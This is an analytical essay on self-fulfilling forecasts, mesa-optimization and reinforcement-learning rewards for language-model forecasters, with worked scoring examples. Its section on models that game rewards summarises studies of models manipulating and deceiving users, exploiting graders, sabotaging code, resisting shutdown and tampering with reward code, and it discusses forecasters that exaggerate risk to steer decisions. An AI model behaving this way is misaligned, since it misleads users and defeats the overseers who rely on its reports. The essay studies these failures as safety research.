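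### Whether the forecaster can represent its own effects

The second premise fails for many forecasters. A model whose only inputs are rainfall and river level cannot learn from them that a town reads its output. Even a model that knows a lot about the world might know that a forecasting machine exists without knowing that it is that machine. John_Maxwell (2019) raises this possibility in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to a parable by Abram Demski in which people argue about whether a powerful prediction machine would start to manipulate events.

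However, a forecaster may not need any notion of itself to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose its training records include the forecasts that the town received in past years, perhaps from an older model. The forecaster can learn from them that floods do less damage after a high forecast, just as it learns that floods follow rain. If its input then includes the forecast about to go out, it can predict the effect of that forecast too.

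Some designs need a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own outputs. Bengio and colleagues want theirs to forecast what would happen if the system released a particular answer, since a guard has to estimate whether releasing it would cause harm. They treat the released answer as something set from outside and ask for the probability of harm given that answer. Because the predictor can forecast its own effects, their safety case has to rest on never rewarding it for using that knowledge.

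### Whether using the knowledge scores better

A forecaster trained only for accuracy on old records gains nothing from knowing how its reports affect events, because its reports had no effect on the recorded outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson consider what such a forecaster would do if it were then asked about an event that its report can influence. It has learned an accurate model of the world and how to make its reports match its beliefs, but it has never learned to choose a report for its consequences.

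They describe the result as a game between two parts of the forecaster. One part sets the report equal to the current belief, and the other revises the belief in response to the report. The game can settle only at an honest report. In the bank with three honest reports, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, a forecaster that maximized its score would compare all the possible reports and announce that a run is certain. The forecaster with two parts does not compare reports. Like repeated retraining, it settles at 0.10 or 0.90 depending on where it starts.

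Treutlein and Hudson prefer this forecaster because it reports what it believes and doesn't optimize its choice among the self-fulfilling forecasts. But nothing makes it choose the forecast that is best for the bank, and they conclude that the safest forecasters predict only what they can't influence. In the town with the sluice gate, no single report stays true once the town hears it, so the two parts would never agree.

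Decision-aware training makes the third premise more plausible, because knowledge of the user can lower the loss even on old records. With the hesitant town that evacuates only at 0.4, training rewards a forecaster that uses information about this hesitation to exaggerate the risk. But for a single town, the forecaster doesn't have to work out how much to exaggerate, because training can store the exaggeration in its parameters, as it did for the lookup table.

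Whether it pays to search while running, instead of relying on habits fixed in training, depends on how varied the situations are. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. They measure optimization by the number of times it halves the set of possible policies, and call each halving a bit. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. If it builds a model that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself, which costs training $f(x)$ bits, each situation receives

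$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose each bit of the model's own search uses up 50 bits of the optimization that training supplies. For a forecaster that faces ten kinds of morning in one town, an extra bit of search gains 1 bit in each situation but takes 5 away from the tuning for it, so fixed habits do better. If the forecaster instead serves 500 towns that have different costs and react differently to the same forecast, the extra bit still gains 1 but takes away only 0.1. Training then favours a model that works out which report would produce the lowest-cost response in each town. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search its mesa-objective.

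They acknowledge that the formula rests on many questionable simplifications. Gradient training changes a model in small steps, so it may never produce a model that searches if a partly developed search does worse than simple habits. A limit on running time also favours habits, since searching takes time. They wrote in 2019 that developers used far more computation to train models than to run them, which also favoured habits. That reason has weakened for language models, which now often reason at length before they answer.

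One of their suggestions fits decision-focused learning closely. If designers build the optimizer into the system by hand and the model supplies only its inputs, the model may be less likely to develop an optimizer of its own. The town's rule for choosing the cheaper action is such a hand-built optimizer. While the town follows its forecasts sensibly, the forecaster needs to supply only a good probability. If the town misuses forecasts, the system must also find the number that will make the town act well, and only the forecaster can do that.

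### What a trained habit aims at

Even if training produces a forecaster that chooses reports for their effects, we would still need to show which effects it would aim at in a new town. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on a reward to pursue that reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In the town, the equivalent would be a forecaster that preferred a falsified cost record to a safe evacuation.

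Turner argues that a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. When a robot puts away rubbish and a person presses a reward button, the algorithm strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, not about the button. If the robot later learns that the button exists, nothing in its history has strengthened a plan to press it. Turner says the same of losses, which change a model's parameters without specifying its goals. On this view, training on the town's costs strengthens something like "when the river is high and rain is heavy, report more than 0.2". If the forecaster were then moved to the hospital, which should act only at 0.5, it would keep reporting numbers that suit the town and are wrong for the hospital, without pursuing any goal.

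Turner argues that keeping the models that get the most reward doesn't necessarily produce models that seek reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who mostly don't try to maximize it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects exactly as much as getting the reward.

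*when is reward ever the optimization target* cites one critic of the general claim, the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits the essay mainly to methods that adjust behaviour directly without a learned model of the environment, and he grants that theorems guarantee reward-seeking for algorithms that try every action often enough. He thinks those theorems are irrelevant to real agents, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. This reply doesn't fit the forecaster on old records well, because the table gives the cost of every action on every day, so the forecaster can try them all safely. But an optimal policy on those records is still only a list of good reports for those days, and many different aims would produce the same list.

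A more serious limit is that the argument is about pursuing the reward, and a forecaster can be dangerous while pursuing something else. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red. A model trained to reach doors there might learn to reach red things instead, and nobody could tell until it met a blue door. In the flood records, low cost goes together with empty houses on stormy mornings, so a searching forecaster trained on them might aim at either one. If it aimed at empty houses, it would frighten people out of their homes even in a town safely on a hill. Despite his essay's title, Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that programmers specify the score and training determines what, if anything, the model aims at.

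*Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* draws this distinction between success metrics, which training uses to change a system, and target states, which the system tries to reach when it acts. Once training stops, only target states influence behaviour. Both operate at once in a system that keeps learning during use, such as a forecaster retrained every week on the town's bills.

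A forecaster could also acquire aims without being trained on outcomes. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that rewards for pleasing evaluators then amplify the problem. If they are right, a language model can begin decision-aware training with some goal-directed habits that the training only has to strengthen. This also weakens Turner's robot example, because a model that has read about rewards can have thoughts about reward from the start of training, which can strengthen those as well. Turner noted in the essay that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

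### Language models that game their rewards

Most experiments on whether such habits persist use chatbots and coding agents, not forecasters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval could be won that way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

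This evidence supports the first three premises for a chatbot, because the models used information about the user to choose what to say and got more approval for it. It is also relevant to forecasters that know who is asking. If such a forecaster overstated the chance of a flood by 20 percentage points to 2% of its readers, its average forecast would be only 0.4 points too high, and an ordinary calibration test would probably miss that. The evidence does not apply to a flood model that gives every reader the same number and gets no feedback on whether they liked it.

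*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in the grading of small, harmless tasks. Afterwards the models pursued the score instead of the task in situations well beyond those in training. They exploited graders on new kinds of task, preferred graders who knew less, and wrote reward functions that were easy to maximize. Some versions also gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples included neither. But the training directly showed the models how to exploit graders, so the study doesn't establish that selecting models on outcomes would have produced this behaviour.

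MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) come closer to that in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This fits Turner's claim that the reward doesn't determine what a model comes to aim at, since the same behaviour was rewarded in both cases. It also shows that some harmful habits do carry over.

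Gaming a task is different from seeking the reward signal itself. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A flood forecaster would be gaming its task if it reported 0.95 when the evidence supported 0.30, which the decision loss allows because it accepts any number above 0.2. To tamper with its reward, the forecaster would have to alter the record of which days flooded. Ordinary training can produce the inflated forecast even if the model has no aim, but altering the record would take a model that could act on its surroundings and had some reason to.

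None of these experiments trained a forecaster on a decision loss and then checked whether it pursued outcomes. A direct check would use the test for agency in a frozen forecaster. It would take a language model trained to forecast for towns with different thresholds and see whether its reports changed when the input stated that nobody would act on them. If the model kept giving the same distorted number, the distortion would be a habit left over from training, and testing the model on a new town would show how far the habit extends.

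## Language-model forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that forecast elections, prices and other events. This makes the forecaster a policy in a weak sense, because its action is to write a probability. But the reward may measure only how well that probability matched the event, and in one simple setting reinforcement learning makes the same average changes to a model as ordinary training on squared error.

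### Rewarding a sampled answer

Suppose a model gives each possible answer $a$ a probability $p_a$. In the town, the answers are "flood" and "no flood". The program picks one answer at random according to these probabilities. The reward is 1 if that answer turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't, minus the probability the model gave it. Let $y_a$ be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A policy gradient multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of the sampled answer's probability, so the average update is

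$$\sum_a p_a\,(y_a - p_a)\,\nabla \ln p_a \;=\; \sum_a (y_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a \;=\; -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - y_a)^2.$$

The first step uses the fact that $p_a \nabla \ln p_a = \nabla p_a$. The last sum is the Brier score over all the answers. Gradient ascent on the reward is therefore gradient descent on half the Brier score. When there are only two answers, the sum counts the same error twice, so half its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary squared error on the flood probability.

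If the model reports a flood probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.30, "flood" earns an average reward of 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65, and "no flood" earns 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Both rewards push the reported flood probability down. When the model reports 0.30, both average rewards are zero, so on average training no longer changes the probability.

The identity holds only if the program treats the subtracted probability as a constant. If the program also differentiates that probability, the model gains by spreading its probability more evenly, and the best report rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

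Sampling also adds noise. On a flood day, squared error pushes an honest report of 0.30 up with a slope of 1.4. The policy gradient has a slope of 2.33 if the model sampled "flood" and 1 if it sampled "no flood", which averages 1.4. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Narrow Decision Models* that, for models that choose among listed options, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, without the variance, when the right answers are on record. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, train such a model directly on the sum of the log and Brier scores. The model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. Its answers mostly settle within four passes, but its confidence keeps rising, so training on a proper score doesn't rule out overconfidence.

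### Rewarding only the right answer

Many language models learn mathematics and programming from a plainer reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the town's model reports a flood probability of $q$ and samples its answer accordingly. When the true probability is 0.30, its average reward is

$$0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q.$$

This is 1 minus the expected absolute error, so the reward pushes every report to 0 or 1. That is reasonable for a model that has to give its best single answer, but the report is no longer an estimate of the probability.

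Most language-model forecasters reason in text and then write a confidence, such as "0.30", beside their answer. This number is separate from the model's probability of sampling the answer, so a reward based only on whether the answer is right doesn't train the model to make the number accurate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this reward on forecasting questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Accuracy improved, but the written confidences scored worse than always writing 0 would have.

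### Comparing several forecasts of one event

Ordinary gradients can't pass through a sampled chain of reasoning, so developers use policy gradients to train the number the model writes. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the program scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If the reward is the negative squared error, the honest number earns the highest average reward over many similar days.

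The standard version of GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can give some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose the model forecasts 0.20 and 0.40 equally often on days with a true flood probability of 0.30. The rewards are −0.64 and −0.36 on flood days, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and −0.04 and −0.16 on dry days, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Dividing by these standard deviations scales up the rewards on dry days more than twice as much as on flood days.

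Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out the effect for any number of outcomes. For large groups, the update behaves as if the true probability of outcome $k$ were proportional to

$$\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when $k$ happens and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the flood example, this turns 0.30 into about 0.16. Once the reports have moved down to around 0.16, the same calculation gives a still lower target, so they drift towards 0 for as long as their spread is large compared with $\epsilon$.

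In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the Brier and log scores and left accuracy about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, because the models became too confident. So a developer can choose a reward that makes honesty optimal and then lose the benefit by rescaling it. Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both leave out the division.

A single outcome is also noisy evidence of how good a forecast was. On a flood day, a report of 0.95 scores better than 0.30, even if 0.30 was the right number that morning. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewards based on single outcomes can reinforce luck and corrupt a model's reasoning. They point to rewards based on how often an event happens in similar situations as a safer choice. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) add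 in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model can earn rewards on forecasting questions without reasoning properly. On a yes-or-no question, for example, even a guess is often right.

### Whether accuracy plus Brier stays honest

Chandak and colleagues trained their model, OpenForecaster, on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gives one answer and its confidence $q$ in that answer. The reward is a Brier-type score, $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, plus another 1 for a right answer. The extra 1 does not depend on $q$, so it does not encourage overconfidence.

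If the answer has a probability $c$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$c + 2cq - q^2 \;=\; c + c^2 - (q-c)^2.$$

The confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q = c$. The best strategy is therefore to give the most probable answer and report an honest confidence in it. The extra point can't distort the confidence because it depends only on the answer.

The model gains more by guessing under the combined reward than under the Brier-type score alone. Answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns nothing. If the model instead makes a guess with a 10% chance of being right and reports that chance, it earns an average of 0.01 under the Brier-type score alone and 0.11 under the combined reward. In the experiments, the model trained on the Brier-type score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. With the combined reward, this fell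 to about 4%, and accuracy rose without a loss in the Brier-type score.

The guarantee covers only the answer the model gives. A report of 40% for one candidate does not show whether the runner-up has 35% or 5%, because the score assigns every other answer a probability of zero.

In one of the summaries it wrote during training, the model reasoned about how to maximize its Brier score, concluded "I need to be honest about my confidence", and gave 0.6. This is a single example, and the written explanation may not be the real cause of the number. Here, reasoning about the score leads to honesty because the forecast can't change the weather. If it could, the same reasoning might not lead to honesty.

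Xu and colleagues also report work comparing a model's written forecasts with probabilities that a simple classifier read from its internal activations. The classifier's probabilities were better calibrated, and many of the forecasts were largely fixed before the model wrote out its reasoning. So some language models may contain something like the private judgment that Murphy's idea of consistency requires, and their written forecasts can differ from it.

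### What current systems train on

OpenForecaster, FutureWorld and AlphaBet all use a Brier-type reward, but they differ in where their questions come from and in how much the model does before it gives a forecast. FutureWorld (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a training environment with questions about events due to resolve the next day. AlphaBet (Ye and colleagues) replays past events at several dates before each one was settled.

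| System | Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | About 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions | Right answer plus Brier-type score; negative squared error for yes-or-no questions | Better Brier-type score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions |
| FutureWorld | Three open models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 new yes-or-no questions a day for 8 days | Negative squared error, calculated the next day | Accuracy, squared error and calibration generally improved over the 8 days |
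| AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 1,028 events, with 3,965 pairs of event and date | Negative Brier score on each date, plus a penalty for invalid output | Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

AlphaBet's Brier score adds the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. The trained model almost matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, which scored 0.624.

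Han and colleagues describe two earlier forecasters trained with Brier rewards. One is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on more than 110,000 settled events from the prediction market Polymarket, and the other is a 120-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. In both cases, a separate step gathered the evidence beforehand, so training affected only how the model used it.

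The questions also affect what these rewards measure. OpenForecaster's developers used a language model to write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the leaked answer.

A less obvious problem with FutureWorld is that it discarded questions whose outcomes it could not retrieve on schedule, an average of 36% of them over five days. Suppose that news of a flood always arrives by the next evening, but news that there was no flood arrives only half the time. If the true probability of a flood is 0.30, floods make up 46% of the questions that remain, and the best report under the reward is 0.46. The forecaster would be trained to report how often floods happen among the events that get a quick answer,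 rather than among all events.

### Searches, notes and repeated forecasts

AlphaBet can search a collection of news articles, read them and run its own Python code before it forecasts. FutureWorld's models have to search the web at least once. Xu and colleagues treat a forecaster's agency as a matter of degree that depends mainly on how many kinds of action it can take and how much each step depends on what it has already found. A model that only writes a number is at the bottom of this scale, and AlphaBet is much higher.

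These searches are actions that training selects for their effect on the final score. Suppose the flood probability is 0.30 on the evidence so far, and a search would find a river gauge reading that changes it to either 0.10 or 0.50, with equal chances. The search reduces the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.17, an improvement of 0.04. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, there is a control incentive on the evidence, because the search affects the score through it, but not on the river, because the search doesn't affect the river.

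Ye and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a perfect forecast splits into two parts, one from evidence the model failed to find and the other from reporting something other than what its evidence supports. Whatever the model has read, its best final forecast is an honest report of what that evidence supports. The model can therefore search in a goal-directed way and still report honestly, provided the search can't change the event.

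To separate gains in search from gains in forecasting, the researchers gave fixed sets of articles to models that couldn't search. These models' Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when they read articles found by AlphaBet rather than by the untrained model. Replacing the untrained model with AlphaBet as the reader of the same articles improved the score by about 0.06. More than half of that gain, 0.035, remained when the readers had only the question. Most of the measured improvement was therefore in reporting probabilities, and some of it didn't depend on the articles.

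The risk from searching grows with the tools a model can use. Xu and colleagues note that broad permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. A forecaster that could place orders or send warnings could also improve its Brier score by making an event easier to predict. AlphaBet searches a stored collection of news articles, so its searches can't influence the events it forecasts. FutureWorld's models search the live web, where they can look up prediction-market prices. A model can score well by copying those prices, and if traders read its forecasts, the prices could reflect its own earlier forecasts.

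AlphaBet also forecasts the same event on several dates. In one version, it carries a notebook of beliefs and evidence from each date to the next. Each forecast is scored separately against the final outcome, so a note gets no credit for helping a later forecast. This version did slightly worse than the one that started fresh on each date, with a Brier score of 0.630 against 0.626. Ye and colleagues suggest that the lack of credit may explain the difference, and they leave adding it to future work.

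When a model trains on past events, crediting its earlier work for later scores would reward little besides useful notes. If its forecasts were public, though, this would also reward Monday's forecast for making Friday's outcome more predictable. Scoring each date separately stops Friday's score from rewarding Monday's forecast, but Monday's forecast is still compared with an outcome that it may have influenced.

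### When a forecast could change its own label

A forecast can influence its own training label only if someone who can affect the event sees the forecast before the event happens, and the outcome is used in training. FutureWorld meets the second condition but not the first. Its program stores each forecast and scores it the following evening, and the training loop has no step that publishes it. Most people couldn't affect many of its events, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. But its daily benchmark includes a question about which words Google will say in an earnings call, and a speaker who saw the forecast could easily use or avoid a word.

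Publishing the forecasts would not automatically teach the model to exploit their effect on the outcome, because GRPO scores several forecasts against one outcome. In the bank example, the chance of a run is 0.10 plus half the published forecast, so 0.20 is the only honest report. Suppose the model writes 0.10 and 0.30, and the developer publishes one of them at random.

| Scoring method | Average squared error of 0.10 | Average squared error of 0.30 |
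|---|---|---|
| Each forecast causes its own outcome | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both forecasts share the outcome caused by the published one | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the lower report does better, as it did under an ordinary policy gradient. In the second row, a lower published forecast still prevents runs, but the unpublished forecast benefits too. Neither report does better on average, so training doesn't push the reports away from 0.20. If they were centred on 0.10, the higher ones would do better. In this example, comparing forecasts within a group leads to the honest forecast, as repeated retraining does.

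The protection disappears if each attempt has its own audience. A health service might tell each patient the chance that they will finish a course of treatment, and that number could affect whether they finish. If training compared scores across patients, it would reward a number for improving its score by changing its own patient's behaviour. The protection also disappears if the developer keeps whichever saved version has the lowest live error, as in population-based training.

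OpenForecaster's reward would strengthen a forecaster's incentive to make its own answers come true. Its expected reward under honest reporting is $c + c^2$, where $c$ is the probability that the answer is correct. If publishing an answer raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected reward would rise by 0.21, compared with 0.11 under the Brier-type score alone. For a yes-or-no question under squared error, the same change would improve the expected score by only 0.01. Honest confidence still maximizes the reward when a correct answer earns an extra point, but that point nearly doubles what the forecaster gains by making its answer come true.

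None of the three training studies tested whether forecasts influenced the outcomes used as their labels. Ye and colleagues' proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster. Han and colleagues discuss prediction-market sites and late outcomes as limitations, but not this possible influence. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for future systems. Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations do not yet establish such effects, because some use historical simulations and the results of live ones are not yet available. A developer could test for influence by publishing forecasts for a random half of the questions and withholding the rest. Different outcomes in the two halves would show that the forecasts influence events. Training one copy of the model on each half would then show whether it learns to use that influence.

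## Why developers add usefulness rewards

Published methods for training language-model forecasters mostly reward accuracy, but people who pay for forecasts usually want a practical result, such as a dry picnic, a cheaper delivery route or a profitable trade. In commercial weather forecasting, this demand can change the published probabilities even when nobody trains a model to meet it.

### A 20% chance of rain

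In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American television network, with records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts, recorded from November 2004 to January 2006, gave the chance of rain at 42 places up to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated. But when the website gave a 20% chance, its most common same-day forecast, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

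Reporting 20% when the true chance is 5.5% raises the expected squared error from 0.052 to 0.073. It can also lead to worse decisions. Someone who would pay 1 to avoid a loss of 10 should carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 10%. If they trusted the website, they would carry it every day the forecast was 20%, at a cost of 1 per day, when leaving it at home would cost 0.55 per day on average. The bias was worst in the warm half of the year, when same-day forecasts averaged 26.2% and rain fell 17.6% of the time.

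The usual explanation is that the channel overstated rain to please its viewers. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind a forecast of rain followed by sunshine but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no such bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver calls the bias deliberate in a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014). In *Best Sellers* (2019), the company ForecastWatch reports from its own analysis that commercial forecasters overstated rain more than the government's National Weather Service did.

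Bickel and Kim, who had also worked closely with Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest changes to the numbers that fitted the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

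The pattern of errors rules out a simple version of the first explanation, in which the channel gave rainy days the same extra weight in every forecast to avoid missing rain. Turning 5.5% into 20% this way would require counting rainy days about 4.3 times as heavily as dry ones. The same weighting would turn 40% into 74%, but the channel's 40% forecasts were about right. Either the channel raised only its low probabilities, or the editing program produced the bias. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

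The bias looks smaller in later data. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. One day ahead, the channel overstated the chance of precipitation by an average of 0.6 percentage points in the warm months, down from 6.4 in the earlier study, but by 3.2 in the cool months, up from 1.4. Across all lead times, rain followed 20% forecasts 17% of the time in the Southeast (regional table *TWC Southeast*) and 16% of the time in the West (*TWC West*). The later study left out same-day forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether the 5.5% figure improved.

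The channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed that people would read this as a lack of knowledge. But it rained about 22% of the time in these data, so a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. In the earlier study, the website gave a 60% chance of rain eight days ahead 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy lowered the quality of the forecasts.

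The National Weather Service's forecasts were also free and mostly more skilful. In the cool months, its next-day forecasts had 47% less squared error than always forecasting the average, and the channel's had 42% less. The channel still had the most popular weather site on the internet. One reason may be that its forecasts covered more convenient hours, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. everywhere, while the government's covered 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the West Coast for much of the year.

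### Accuracy as the wrong target

Operations researchers have a more respectable reason for departing from accuracy, because a better-fitting model can lead to worse decisions. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's example, a driver who chose roads using the lines that best fitted the cost data often took the wrong one.

Liu's tutorial extends the argument from the loss to the data. If one road is obviously better in some conditions, more records of those conditions improve the cost estimates but not the decisions, so Liu recommends collecting records near the point where the best choice changes. A concern for usefulness can therefore influence even a forecaster trained purely on squared error. For example, a flood forecaster trained mostly on mornings with a flood probability near 0.2 would still have an honest training loss, but it would have learned less about mornings near 0.5, the probability at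 which the hospital acts.

These researchers don't want the forecast to mislead anyone. They assume it goes into one optimization program, and they judge the two together. That assumption fails when the forecast also appears on a dashboard, or when another department reuses it because it looks like an ordinary estimate of demand or cost.

### Ranking forecasters by trading returns

Finance has long judged forecasts partly by returns. Xu and colleagues note that M6, a financial forecasting competition, highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. Language models are now also judged by returns, on prediction markets. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of about 25%.

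Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduce Prophet Arena in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. The benchmark tested models on 1,367 events from prediction markets, giving every model the same news and prices. The researchers report accuracy, calibration and market returns because they think no single measure fully captures the quality of a forecast.

| Benchmark | What the model does | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
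| Prophet Arena | Gives a probability for each market | Brier score by default, with simulated returns from betting on the model's probabilities alongside |
| Prediction Arena | Trades real money on Kalshi and Polymarket | Value of its account |
| Foresight Arena | Gives probabilities for live markets | Brier score, and improvement over the market price |
| ForecastBench | Gives a probability for each question | Brier score |

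*How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes Prophet Arena's scoring, which uses simulated returns to complement the Brier score. *Prediction Arena* (2026) makes returns the main measure, on the grounds that a model can profit only by identifying events the market has mispriced.

Measures of accuracy and usefulness can disagree sharply. In one widely used set of questions, the best language model scored 0.109 (lower is better) although its prompt included the market price, while the price alone scored 0.096. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the model would have done better by repeating the price. That would have raised its accuracy ranking, but forecasts identical to the price would never have given a reason to trade. *AIA Forecaster* reports a score of 0.075 for its own system, which is also given the price.

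Returns also depend on where a model trades and on the timing and size of its bets. In Prediction Arena, models trade a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but choose their own on Polymarket, so their Polymarket account values partly measure how well they pick markets.

A study of the 2024 American elections, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), compares the exchanges with each other. On the national presidential contest, Polymarket's daily prices were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.166 against Kalshi's 0.185. Someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded on Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar. In the governor races, Kalshi was slightly more accurate, and the same strategy lost money. Accuracy and trading profit therefore favored the same exchange in each case, but a modest difference in accuracy came with a very large profit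 in the presidential contest, and the national result rests on a single election. The study attributes another trading profit to an exchange's rules rather than to better forecasting.

A single upset can have a similar effect on a model's record. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI*, a promotional article about Prophet Arena, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Over a hundred equal bets, that win alone would add about 8 cents per dollar to the average return but improve the model's average squared error relative to the market's by only 0.003.

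### Which bets reward an honest number

Whether profit rewards honest forecasts depends on the betting rule. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.30 and its Yes contract costs 25 cents. A forecaster that reports more than 0.25 buys Yes, and one that reports less buys the opposite contract for 75 cents. The table compares three ways of setting the stake:

- buying one contract whatever the size of the disagreement;
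- buying 100 contracts for each dollar of difference between the forecast and the price;
- Kelly betting, which stakes the share of one's wealth that would make it grow fastest if the forecast were true.

| Report | Expected squared error | Average profit, one contract | Average profit, stake proportional to the gap | Typical change in wealth per Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.214 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −0.3% |
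| 0.30 | 0.210 | $0.05 | $0.25 | +0.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.633 | $0.05 | $3.50 | −78% |

With one contract per bet, the market price of 0.25 works like the town's threshold. Every report above it earns the same, and a report of 0.24 loses money even though it is far closer to the truth than 0.95. With proportional stakes, the exaggerated report of 0.95 earns the most because it leads to a larger purchase of an underpriced contract.

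Kelly betting penalises exaggeration. A bettor who reports $q$ when the price is $m$ ends up with $q/m$ times their wealth if the event happens and $(1-q)/(1-m)$ times if it doesn't. The logarithm of that change is

$$\ln\frac{q}{m}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{1-q}{1-m}\ \text{ if it does not,}$$

which is the improvement in the log score over the market price. The log score is strictly proper, so the honest report is best, provided that the bet doesn't change the price or the event. A developer who wanted a reward denominated in money could use this one without giving up calibration. Rewarding the average number of dollars won would be a different matter, even though both could appear in a product description as "trained on trading performance".

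Recent work studies the betting rule separately from the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays the archived decisions of an agent that traded on Polymarket and applies five staking rules to the same forecasts. The Brier score is therefore the same for all five, and any difference in profit comes from the rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) derives betting strategies from proper scoring rules. It reports that an agent using one of these strategies earned an encouraging return with real money over a month on Kalshi, but this is the developers' own claim and covers a short period.

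### Training on approval

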